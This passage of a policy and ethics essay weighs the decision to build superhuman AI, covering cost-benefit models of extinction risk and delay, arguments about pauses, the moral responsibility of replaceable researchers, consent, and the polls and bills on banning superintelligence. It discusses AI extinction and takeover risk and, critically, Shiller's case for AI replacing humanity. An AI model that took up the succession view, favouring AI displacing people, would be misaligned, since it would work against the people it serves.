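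The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on whether extending lives requires superhuman AI. In Jones's model, people who refuse the AI never live longer than they do now. If ordinary research or specialised medical AI could achieve some of the same gains, the acceptable risk would fall back towards 5%.

This assumption matters even more when Jones gives the future more weight. If AI creates infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3%, because extinction would destroy more value. If it also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every future generation would live longer too. The 91% figure assumes that people who refused the AI would go without better medicine for all those generations, which seems unlikely.

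Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added this option to Jones's model. He later found a mistake in his code, and in the corrected version pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### What it is worth paying for safety

Jones has also asked how much people should spend to reduce the danger. He estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP during the covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least that high.

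If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per capita. Spread over twenty years, that amount could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP is justified even if future generations are given no weight. In the United States alone, 1% would be around $300 billion a year.

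Spending to reduce the risks of superhuman AI is easier to defend than a verdict on whether to build it. A person can think the gamble is worth taking and still want better odds, just as a patient who has agreed to an operation will pay for a good surgeon. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general.

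### What a year's delay costs

People can also choose when to build superhuman AI. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or about 0.75%. Suppose, to simplify, that superhuman AI would prevent all these deaths if it went well, and that only people now alive count. Waiting a year then means losing 0.75% of them. Extinction would kill everyone, so cutting the risk of it by one percentage point saves 1% of them on average. A year's delay therefore saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

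The exact threshold is slightly lower, because AI would have saved the people who die during the wait only if it had gone well. If the risk after the wait is 20%, a cut of 0.6 percentage points is enough. If it is 50%, the threshold is less than 0.4 points.

By this standard, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would justify many of the delays under discussion. Amodei has proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If that delayed the end of ordinary deaths by five months, about 26 million people would die, and the delay would need to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.3 percentage points to be worthwhile. Lifland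 estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Longer delays are harder to justify. Lifland believes that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. A ten-year delay would result in the deaths of 7–8% of the people now alive. The delay is worthwhile for someone who thinks the risk is 50% and that ten years of research would remove most of it, but not for someone who thinks the risk is only 5%, since even removing it entirely would not make up for the deaths.

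### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom reached a very different answer in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), where he counted everyone who could ever live if humanity spread to other galaxies. Each year of delay loses a vast number of possible lives. But extinction loses all of them, and the galaxies will last for billions of years. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If only people now alive count, the same reduction is worth a delay of about sixteen months.

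Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only people now alive and is much more favourable to speed. This need not mean he has changed his mind. In the forum version, he writes that he had planned to analyse the interests of future people too, but set this aside for later work that "might never get done". He also warns that the best date, all things considered, depends on factors the paper leaves out.

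Neither way of counting is satisfactory alone. Most people would think something important had been lost if everyone now alive lived happily but had no descendants. But few would agree to let their parents die of curable diseases for the sake of people ten million years from now. Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on reasoning that would justify such extreme sacrifices by the present generation.

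### An operation with a high risk of death

Bostrom compares building superhuman AI to heart surgery on a patient who may die on the operating table but will certainly die of the disease without treatment. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that people who fear superhuman AI sometimes make.

Bostrom supposes that people now have 40 more years to live on average. If superhuman AI could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Building it immediately would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

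The 97% figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The figure also assumes that a year of life centuries from now is worth as much as next year. If each year is worth 3% less than the one before, a discount rate that Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, the figure falls to about 44%.

Bostrom then considers waiting for safety research to reduce the risk. The best time to wait is:

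*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are people's yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. Waiting makes little sense if research barely reduces the risk, and a short wait is enough if research reduces it very quickly. A long delay is justified only if the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

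However, the formula overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces the average of 40 more years. But most people now alive are fairly young, and only about 0.75% of them die in a year. If the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait under the formula is about eight months. With actual death rates, the first year of waiting cuts the risk by two percentage points, and deaths during that year offset only about 0.6 points of that gain. Waiting remains worthwhile for roughly ten years, until the risk is down to about 7%. The best wait would be shorter if AI also made life much better, as Bostrom assumes in later versions of his model.

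Those versions also distinguish the time before anyone can build superhuman AI from the time between building it and deploying it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after developers have built the system, because they can then test it directly. He therefore recommends "swift to harbor, slow to berth": moving quickly until the system is built, then pausing for some months or a few years before deployment.

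This plan is sensible if developers can keep the finished system contained, and if competition allows them to stop when they are closest to success. Both conditions are doubtful. A month of delay at that point might improve safety more than a month of delay earlier, but developers would also have the strongest reasons not to delay. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

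### Probabilities that nobody knows

All these calculations depend on the probability of disaster, which nobody can reliably estimate. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) he doubts that people will settle the main uncertainties in time. Amodei seems to think that the right choices could make the risk very small. In Jones's first model, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1%, but never to switch it on if the risk is 2%.

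One response is to work backwards, as Jones does in his second model, by calculating the highest acceptable risk and then asking whether anyone has good reason to believe the true risk is lower. If the limit is 5%, a developer who cannot rule out a 20% risk should not go ahead. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to build, but it does not settle whether to build when the limit could be anywhere from 2% to 97%.

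Testing could help, but perhaps not where it would matter most. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose developers think the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 95%, and the system passes. They can then be about 95% confident that the risk is 10%. But if they had thought the risk equally likely to be 10% or 20%, a pass would raise their confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 53%. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system, but many of the limits in Jones's tables differ by less than the tests could detect.

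Uncertainty alone is not a reason to do nothing, because people also don't know how many lives superhuman AI would save. But it strengthens the case for delay if people could learn more by waiting.

### Decisions that people cannot undo

People who delay building superhuman AI can usually still build it later, but extinction is permanent. A simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out this difference. Jones cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that delaying the adoption of a transformative technology can be best if some of its harms are hard to reverse.

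The simplified model shows why waiting to learn the risk can be better than building now. Suppose that the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 0% or 40%, and that a year of research would reveal which. The average risk is 20%, which is below the 28% that logarithmic utility allows, so building now looks worthwhile. It gives an 80% chance of 8.3 units of utility, or about 6.6 on average. If people wait and build only if the risk is zero, they have an equal chance of getting 8.3 units by building or 6 by not building, or about 7.2 on average. This gain is much larger than the utility normally lost to a year's delay.

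The argument works only if people can resume after waiting. In a November post on the forum LessWrong, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that they probably could not. wolajacy attributes progress in AI to cheaper computing and growing investment. Investment depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and the mood of the markets. Fast progress attracts investment, which speeds up progress further. A pause would break this cycle, and restarting it would be hard. wolajacy concludes that a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a period when funding collapses, and that never building superhuman AI would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

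If a pause were even fairly likely to become permanent, that would matter a great deal on Bostrom's assumptions. Suppose a five-year pause would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, and people would have 1,400 years of life with successful AI and 40 without it. The pause is then worthwhile only if the chance of never restarting is below about 8%. But not everyone has reason to fear a permanent pause. Someone who would accept at most a 13% risk, and who thinks the actual risk is 20%, would rather superhuman AI were never built than built now.

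### Would investment come back?

A pause would plausibly hurt investment. Investors value AI companies for what they expect future models to earn, and a long ban on better models would lower those expectations. American nuclear power shows that an industry can stall for decades once people stop building. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites the bans on human cloning and on inheritable changes to human genes, which may never end.

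But investment would not necessarily end for good. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, and it recovered both times. Cheaper computing, the other force in wolajacy's argument, would also make a restart easier. If a dollar bought twice as much computing every two and a half years, the same budget would buy ten times as much after about eight years. Today's models would still exist, so investors would know far more about what AI can do than they did after earlier collapses. Some critics of a pause worry instead that if chips and algorithms kept improving during it, developers might advance explosively when it ended. Bostrom also lists this danger.

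Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that AI development, once stopped, would not restart for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think. Grace compares the worry to that of someone on fire who refuses help for fear of never being warm again. The argument is persuasive that demand for AI would last, and cloning never had such demand. It is weaker against Bostrom's suggestion that each generation of leaders might find its own reasons to postpone the launch a little longer.

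The costs and benefits also depend on the type of pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version in which one company stops training more capable models, moves staff to safety research and products, and resumes if others do not follow. The company would still have something to sell. Bostrom thinks a pause by the leading developer is unlikely to become permanent, because it ends when a rival catches up. He is more worried about a strictly enforced international ban, because it would stop development everywhere.

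Investors can evidently cope with a shock or a few weeks' interruption, although a ban lasting years would be a much harder test. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026, then restricted access to OpenAI's. Investment continued. The recent crisis over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is wolajacy's example of how easily investors take fright. But Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, reports that Anthropic's stock market listing was due on 19 November, when Nvidia was already looking for Huang's successor.

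A pause could therefore cause a long slump in investment, and a ten-year slump would be a disaster for an 80-year-old hoping for a cure. But the evidence that a pause would end investment permanently is weak, and an argument for delay can count a long slump among the harms of delay.

### Gains and risks for different people

The risk worth accepting can differ greatly from person to person. In the simplified model with relative risk aversion of 2, someone with average American consumption should accept a risk of up to 13% for a tenfold gain. Someone with half that consumption should accept up to 26%, and someone with twice as much only 6%. Jones likewise expects poorer people to be more willing to take the risk. Bostrom adds that old and sick people have more reason to hurry than young and healthy ones, and that a society that prioritizes the worst off should therefore launch sooner.

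This argument assumes that the worst off would share in the gains. If AI made its owners a thousand times richer and left a farmer in Malawi as before, the farmer should accept no risk. The people who decide how fast to build AI are mostly rich and healthy, unlike those in whose name Bostrom argues for speed. On this reasoning, these decision-makers should be especially cautious, unless they expect profits or glory that others would not get. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should take even bigger risks.

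Concern for relatives further complicates the weighing. A grandmother might want superhuman AI soon for her own sake but later for the sake of her grandchildren, who might want it sooner for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. People may also simply want the world to continue, and a sum of life-years doesn't count that wish.

Bostrom notes that the probability of doom in his model could equally stand for the fraction of humanity that superhuman AI is expected to kill. Because his first calculation adds up lives, it would then justify killing almost 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. A shared gamble is fairer, because everyone has the same chance of surviving, but it would still expose billions of people to a danger they never agreed to. Unlike the killing of 97%, it could also leave no survivors. Jones,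 too, treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, but he recognises that many people would disagree and that their view could lower the acceptable risk.

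## Moral responsibility when someone else would build it anyway

Many of the people building advanced AI accept that superhuman AI could end in disaster. A common defence of their work is that refusing to do it would change nothing, because someone else would do it instead. If that is right, inevitability takes away moral choice, or leaves only the choice that Mechanize's founders recognise, of who goes first. The full argument is:

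1. If I refuse to do this work, someone else will do it.
2. The result will then be just as bad as if I had done it.
3. An action is wrong only if it makes the result worse.
4. Therefore it is not wrong for me to do this work.

A critic can question whether a replacement would really appear and do as much harm, or can deny that only results matter.

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who justifies taking a job in chemical weapons research by arguing that someone else would do it anyway. A hired killer could make the same argument, since someone else will always take the money. Few people would accept this excuse from a killer, but Glover, who judged actions mainly by their consequences, thought it was hard for anyone with that view to refute.

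People often answer the argument that someone else would build it anyway by asking what would happen if everyone acted on it. Glover rejects this reply. A country that disarmed because the world would be better if every country did so might be destroyed by one that had kept its weapons. Similarly, a careful AI company that closed down on principle might only help a reckless rival.

He thought the side effects of taking the job were more likely to provide an answer. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for something useful to do instead. Refusing on principle makes the work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and the scientist can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive an employer every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of life.

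At the end of 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany was not close to having an atomic bomb. His departure did not prevent the bombing of Hiroshima eight months later. But he later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and in 1995 he and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize. Leaving gave him unusual moral authority, although some colleagues who stayed also became effective campaigners.

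Glover admits that side effects will not always decide the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job.

### A tenth of a very large number

The argument also treats a likely replacement as a certain one. If someone else would do the same work with probability *r*, refusing prevents it with probability 1 − *r*. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher's work would raise the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is 8,200 deaths on average. If *r* is 90%, refusing still prevents a tenth of those deaths.

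| Chance of a replacement | Deaths prevented by refusing, on average |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8,200 |
| 90% | 820 |
| 99% | 82 |
| 99.99% | About 1 |

Even a researcher who is 99.99% sure that someone else would take their place should expect doing the job to cause about one death, and most people would turn down such a job.

Derek Parfit argues in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (1984) that even a one-in-a-million chance matters when a great many people could die or when people take the chance very often. He gives the example of nuclear engineers. If they ignored every risk that small, each of the many parts in a reactor might have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, and with many reactors a catastrophe would soon happen.

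The same discount applies to the good the work would do. If the researcher's AI would also cure diseases, refusing the job gives up a tenth of those cures. Being replaceable shrinks the benefits and harms in the same proportion, so it can't make a harmful job harmless, though it does make the researcher's salary and family count for more by comparison.

A replacement might also do more harm. If someone 20% more dangerous would take the job with 90% probability, the expected harm from refusing is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times the harm from accepting, so refusing makes things slightly worse. This argument is better than the original, and it is the one careful AI companies need. It is strongest for people who expect the first developer of superhuman AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else, a view that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls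 the dominance doctrine. But the paper notes that this doctrine assumes the developer can control the AI, an assumption Vinge doubted.

The chance of a replacement also depends on what other people believe. Suppose three other candidates could do the job, and each would independently accept it with 80% probability. There is a 99.2% chance that at least one would accept, so refusing would prevent the work less than 1% of the time. If each candidate's probability of accepting were 50%, refusing would prevent the work 12.5% of the time, and if it were 20%, 51% of the time. Refusing therefore achieves more when others are inclined to refuse too. Glover calls this kind of self-reinforcing effect a spiral and compares it to a run on a currency, in which people sell because others are selling.

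Belief in inevitability has the opposite effect. Candidates who are sure that someone will take the job see no point in turning it down, so one of them takes it. But doubting that the work is inevitable will not stop it if there are enough candidates. With a hundred candidates instead of three, someone would almost certainly accept, even if each had only a 20% chance of accepting. Refusals therefore matter most while few people can do the work.

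### Harm that people do together

A harm can be divided among so many people that no one's contribution is noticeable. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village, each taking one villager's lunch. A week later they return with uneasy consciences, and each takes a single bean from every plate. Nobody could notice the loss of one bean, but each plate holds a hundred beans, so the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when a harm is a matter of degree, each person who adds to it is responsible for a share, however small.

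Suppose that a thousand engineers together bring superhuman AI forward by a year, or about nine hours each. If that year would have made the transition much safer, an engineer who dismisses nine hours as nothing is reasoning like the bandits. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on Glover, describes a similar mistake about famine relief. A donor may be right that one gift won't end a famine, but wrong to infer that it won't make a significant difference to anyone.

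Parfit partly agrees with the replaceability argument. If someone else will certainly save one person's life, and only I can save another person's arm, I should save the arm, because I get no credit for a rescue that would have happened without me. But suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit thinks both act wrongly because they kill him together, and he would have lived if both had acted differently. The same excuse would be no better coming from two companies that each built a fatal AI.

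A safety-minded company might claim an exception. In another of Parfit's cases, one person has already given a man a fatal poison. A second person can save a bystander, but only by doing something that kills the dying man a few minutes early and without pain. Parfit thinks the second person should do it, and that only the poisoner has done wrong. A company that entered a race it could not stop, and made the result less deadly, would be in a similar position. The defence fails if its rivals were racing partly because of the company, since the company then helped make the danger unavoidable.

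Parfit also says that people can each do the best they can, given what the others do, and still act wrongly together. This fits the assurance game, in which two companies race only because neither trusts the other to be cautious. Racing may be the right choice for each company at the time, but both are still responsible for not trying harder to reach an agreement.

### George the chemist

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams challenges the idea that only results matter. His example is George, a chemist in poor health who can't find work. George's wife has to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older colleague offers to get George a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who would probably push the research along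 faster.

A utilitarian, who thinks the right action is whatever produces the most happiness overall, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams thinks this is wrong because people are specially responsible for what they themselves do. George's opposition to these weapons may be central to how he lives, and Williams finds it absurd to expect him to drop it because another man's ambitions have changed which choice produces the most happiness. He calls this an attack on George's integrity, by which he means the connection between a person's convictions and actions.

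Williams would not be satisfied with defending George's refusal by its side effects, either. He thinks philosophers accept weak evidence for such effects when they support the respectable answer. George is too obscure for his example to influence many people, and his rivals have probably already made up their minds.

Glover replies that integrity can be self-indulgent when other people suffer for it. He recalls a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire, whose one good deed was giving a beggar an onion. An angel tries to pull her out with the onion. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion, and the onion breaks. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) adds that utilitarians would ask George whether his commitments are worth having.

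Glover's reply is strong if George knows that refusing will lead to more deaths. In practice he has only the prediction of a colleague who wants him to accept. An AI researcher whose employer says that every other company is worse should be wary for the same reason.

Williams is less sure about a second case. A traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will kill one. Williams supposes that Jim should probably accept. The villagers in front of him are begging him to do it. AI developers who join a dangerous race to make it less deadly are in effect claiming to be in Jim's position, but most of the people whose lives are at stake have not asked for their help.

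### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more interested in how believing the replaceability argument affected people than in whether it was valid. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. According to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, he had not anticipated how much some users wanted to be fooled. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience" because it relieves everyone who believes it of responsibility.

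*Computer Power and Human Reason* also distinguishes deciding from choosing. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, deciding is a kind of computation, which people can eventually program a machine to do. Choosing requires judgement, which can take account of things that can't be expressed as numbers, such as emotions. A satnav can decide which road to the hospital is quicker, but choosing whether to take a dying father there when he would rather stay at home requires judgement.

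By this standard, the calculation that gave 820 deaths was a decision, and anyone with the same figures would get the same answer. The researcher still has to choose whether to take the job, and cannot later use the calculation to avoid responsibility for that choice.

Weizenbaum thought that computers would always lack compassion and wisdom, which is harder to take for granted now that AI systems can discuss grief or duty sensibly. But his case didn't rest only on their limits. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) notes that he granted that a computer might develop a sense of itself, and still opposed giving it choices that belong to people. The part of his view that holds up best is that a person who follows excellent moral advice from a machine is still answerable for following it.

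Weizenbaum also proposed two tests for research that scientists should refuse to do. The first was whether the very idea would disgust any civilised person, as he thought connecting an animal's brain to a computer should. The second was whether the work would have irreversible effects that nobody could fully foresee, and would not meet a pressing need that people could not easily meet in another way. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, finds Weizenbaum's general argument for moral limits on science eloquent but these tests weaker. Disgust is a poor guide, since implants that connect brains to computers now help some paralysed people to communicate. Superhuman AI would clearly have irreversible effects that nobody could fully foresee, so the result of the second test depends on how badly people need it.

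### Joy and Kurzweil

Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil disagreed about that need a generation ago. Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, argued in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000) that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and usually a government, but small groups might use the new technologies, and some of the products might copy themselves. Joy called for relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He took the atomic scientists as a warning that a project can gather momentum until nobody feels able to stop it, and he wanted scientists to take personal responsibility before that happened.

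In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil asked whether anyone should tell millions of people with cancer that all bioengineering was cancelled because somebody might misuse it. He also argued that a broad ban would require a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. But he accepted giving up narrower kinds of work, such as building tiny machines that could copy themselves in the wild.

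The cancer example is a good reason not to give up a whole field of research, since the same knowledge can lead to a treatment or a weapon. It is a much weaker objection to giving up one dangerous product. Supporters of a ban on superhuman AI usually want to keep specialised medical AI, so their proposal is closer to the kind of relinquishment that Kurzweil accepted. He could answer that a general superhuman intelligence is what would cure the hardest diseases. That may be true, but the existence of cancer does not show how much more superhuman AI could do than safer tools.

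Joy's hope that scientists would police themselves also met objections. The legal scholar John McGinnis pointed out that governments could pressure scientists, profits could tempt them, and many would disagree with Joy or not know which research was dangerous. Even so, an oath that only some scientists took could matter, provided that few people were able to do the work. In the example with three other candidates, reducing each one's chance of accepting from 80% to 50% made a refusal about sixteen times as effective.

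### Taking a risk for everyone

People are entitled to take large risks with their own lives that they aren't entitled to impose on others. An astronaut can accept a one-in-fifty chance of dying to go into space, but can't force a neighbour to take the same risk. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people tolerate risks about a thousand times greater when they take them voluntarily. Later researchers disputed the figure, but few doubt that consent matters.

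Scientists have previously faced the question of whether to risk everyone's lives. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They concluded, correctly, that it would not. But they decided this in secret, and nobody outside the project had a say.

Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict. Aeroplanes occasionally crash into the homes of people who never fly, so a single objector could ground them all. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests a weaker condition, that people may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger each other, for example, but they all get to use the roads. AI developers could say that everyone will share in the cures and the wealth, but to meet Hansson's condition they would have to show that these benefits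 would reach the people they endanger. Extinction would also leave no one to compensate, unlike a fatal crash, after which a court can award compensation to the victim's family.

Dying people might object that they never consented to a delay either. A 70-year-old woman with incurable cancer could die because others delayed superhuman AI to make it safer. The usual answer is that killing people is worse than failing to save them. By that reasoning, she may try a dangerous drug herself, but she may not put it in the town's water supply to get it tested sooner.

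This answer would not satisfy Glover, who doubts that an action is worse than an omission with the same foreseeable result. If he is right, her death from a delay counts as much as a death caused by AI, and the question has to be decided by comparing the risks numerically.

But even if the gamble is a good one, that alone does not entitle a company to take it for everyone. A surgeon who is sure that an operation is in a patient's interest still has to ask for consent. Surgeons may operate without asking when the patient is unconscious and would die before waking, but humanity can answer, even if people answer slowly and disagree with each other.

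### Making way for AI

Some people would welcome superhuman AI even if it displaced humans. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it.

The philosopher Derek Shiller defends this view in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017). He argues that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations much better lives if this requires only a fairly small sacrifice. People may one day be able to design artificial beings whose lives would be far better than human lives. If the world's resources could not support both, it would be better for the artificial beings to take humanity's place. This would not require killing anyone, since people could stop having children. The humans who would otherwise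 have been born do not exist yet, so it is hard to see why they have a better claim to the future than the artificial beings. Preferring them because they are human looks rather like preferring members of one's own race.

Williams rejected that comparison in a late essay, "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without people. If some humans were persuaded and offered to help, Williams thought the right question for them would be whose side they were on. Racists have to invent reasons for their preference, but people who care about humanity don't need to prove that it is the best thing in the universe, any more than parents need to prove that their child is the best in the school.

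This explains why people may resist their own replacement, but it will not persuade someone who feels no such loyalty. A better reply to them is that Shiller's argument depends on designers being able to choose what their successors are like. At present nobody can reliably tell whether an AI system feels anything. If superhuman AI felt nothing, handing it the world would leave nobody to enjoy the better lives that were supposed to justify the sacrifice. Competition also favours AI that helps its owner win, and such AI may not have a life worth living. Supporters of succession therefore have their own reason to want a delay until people know how to make a successor that could benefit from taking humanity's place.

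## How publics and governments have tried to decide

If AI developers need people's consent, people need some way to give or refuse it. Collective decisions usually happen in stages: people form opinions, some of them organise around a demand, a legislature passes a law, and officials enforce it. For a danger that crosses borders, governments also have to agree with each other. By early December 2026, slowing or forbidding superhuman AI had plenty of support from the public and from organised campaigns, but the best-known bills to ban it, in the United States and Britain, had not become law.

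### What people tell pollsters

The AP-NORC Center, which polls for the Associated Press, reported on 8 October 2026 that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both main parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one.

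Neither AP-NORC nor Quinnipiac asked whether anyone should build superhuman AI. People who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast may have been thinking of their jobs, their children's homework or a nearby data centre. Quinnipiac's 73% combines people who are very worried with people who are only somewhat worried, and the second group may still be willing to go ahead.

An October 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults addressed the question more directly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, commissioned it. In the poll, 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or wanted nobody to develop it at all, while about 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The Institute had an interest in the result, but its choice of wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

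Opinion outside the United States is more mixed. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Ipsos runs its international surveys online and generally warns that its samples in countries such as India and Brazil are more urban, educated and well-off than the population, so the excitement may partly reflect the views of the people most likely to gain from AI. Even so, a decision based on American opinion might not be the one the rest of humanity would make.

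We also learn little from these polls about what people would give up. Support for a policy often falls when people have to pay for it. In a 2018 AP-NORC poll, 57% of Americans were willing to pay an extra dollar a month to fight climate change, but only 23% were willing to pay $40. Jones argues for spending at least 1% of American GDP on AI safety, which would cost about $75 a month for every American. A long pause could cost more, and it might delay a cure until it was too late to help a family member. Pollsters could usefully ask how long a delay people would accept, what they would give up for it, and whether their answers would change if China kept developing AI.

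### Demands

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 100,000 people have signed. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports developing it.

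The conditions require both a judgement about risk and something like consent. An assurance from the companies would not be enough, and neither would public enthusiasm for a machine that scientists thought dangerous. But the Statement does not specify who decides when scientists agree broadly enough. It also does not specify which public has to support the project, though Americans and Indians might disagree about it.

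*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) calls for "keeping humans in charge of artificial intelligence". Its supporters are mainly organisations that seldom campaign together. The Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed it, as did the Progressive Democrats of America, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Unions and churches can get their members to write to politicians, which people who sign a statement online may never do. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Bannon, on the right, and Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, have also joined forces against data centres.

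In the magazine *Noema* in September 2026, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, called for a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI. This would be a more direct way of finding out what people would choose. Organisers select ordinary people by lottery so that the group resembles the population. The members hear from experts and campaigners on different sides, discuss the question over several weekends, and vote on recommendations. This addresses the main weakness of polls by giving members time to learn the drawbacks of a delay and change their minds.

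Earlier assemblies had very different effects, depending on what governments did with their recommendations. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, which politicians had avoided for decades, and 66% of voters backed the change in a referendum the following year. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them.

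An assembly might also be too slow. The Irish process took about a year and a half from the assembly's first meeting to the referendum. If Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, an assembly that worked at that speed might not report until after one had arrived. A faster assembly would give its members less time to learn about a subject on which experts disagree. An assembly in one country also could not speak for other countries, although a global one is possible in principle.

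### The American bill

On 23 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence in the United States and temporarily stop work on the most advanced AI below that level. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that violators could in some cases face up to 20 years in prison, and that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill. One of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

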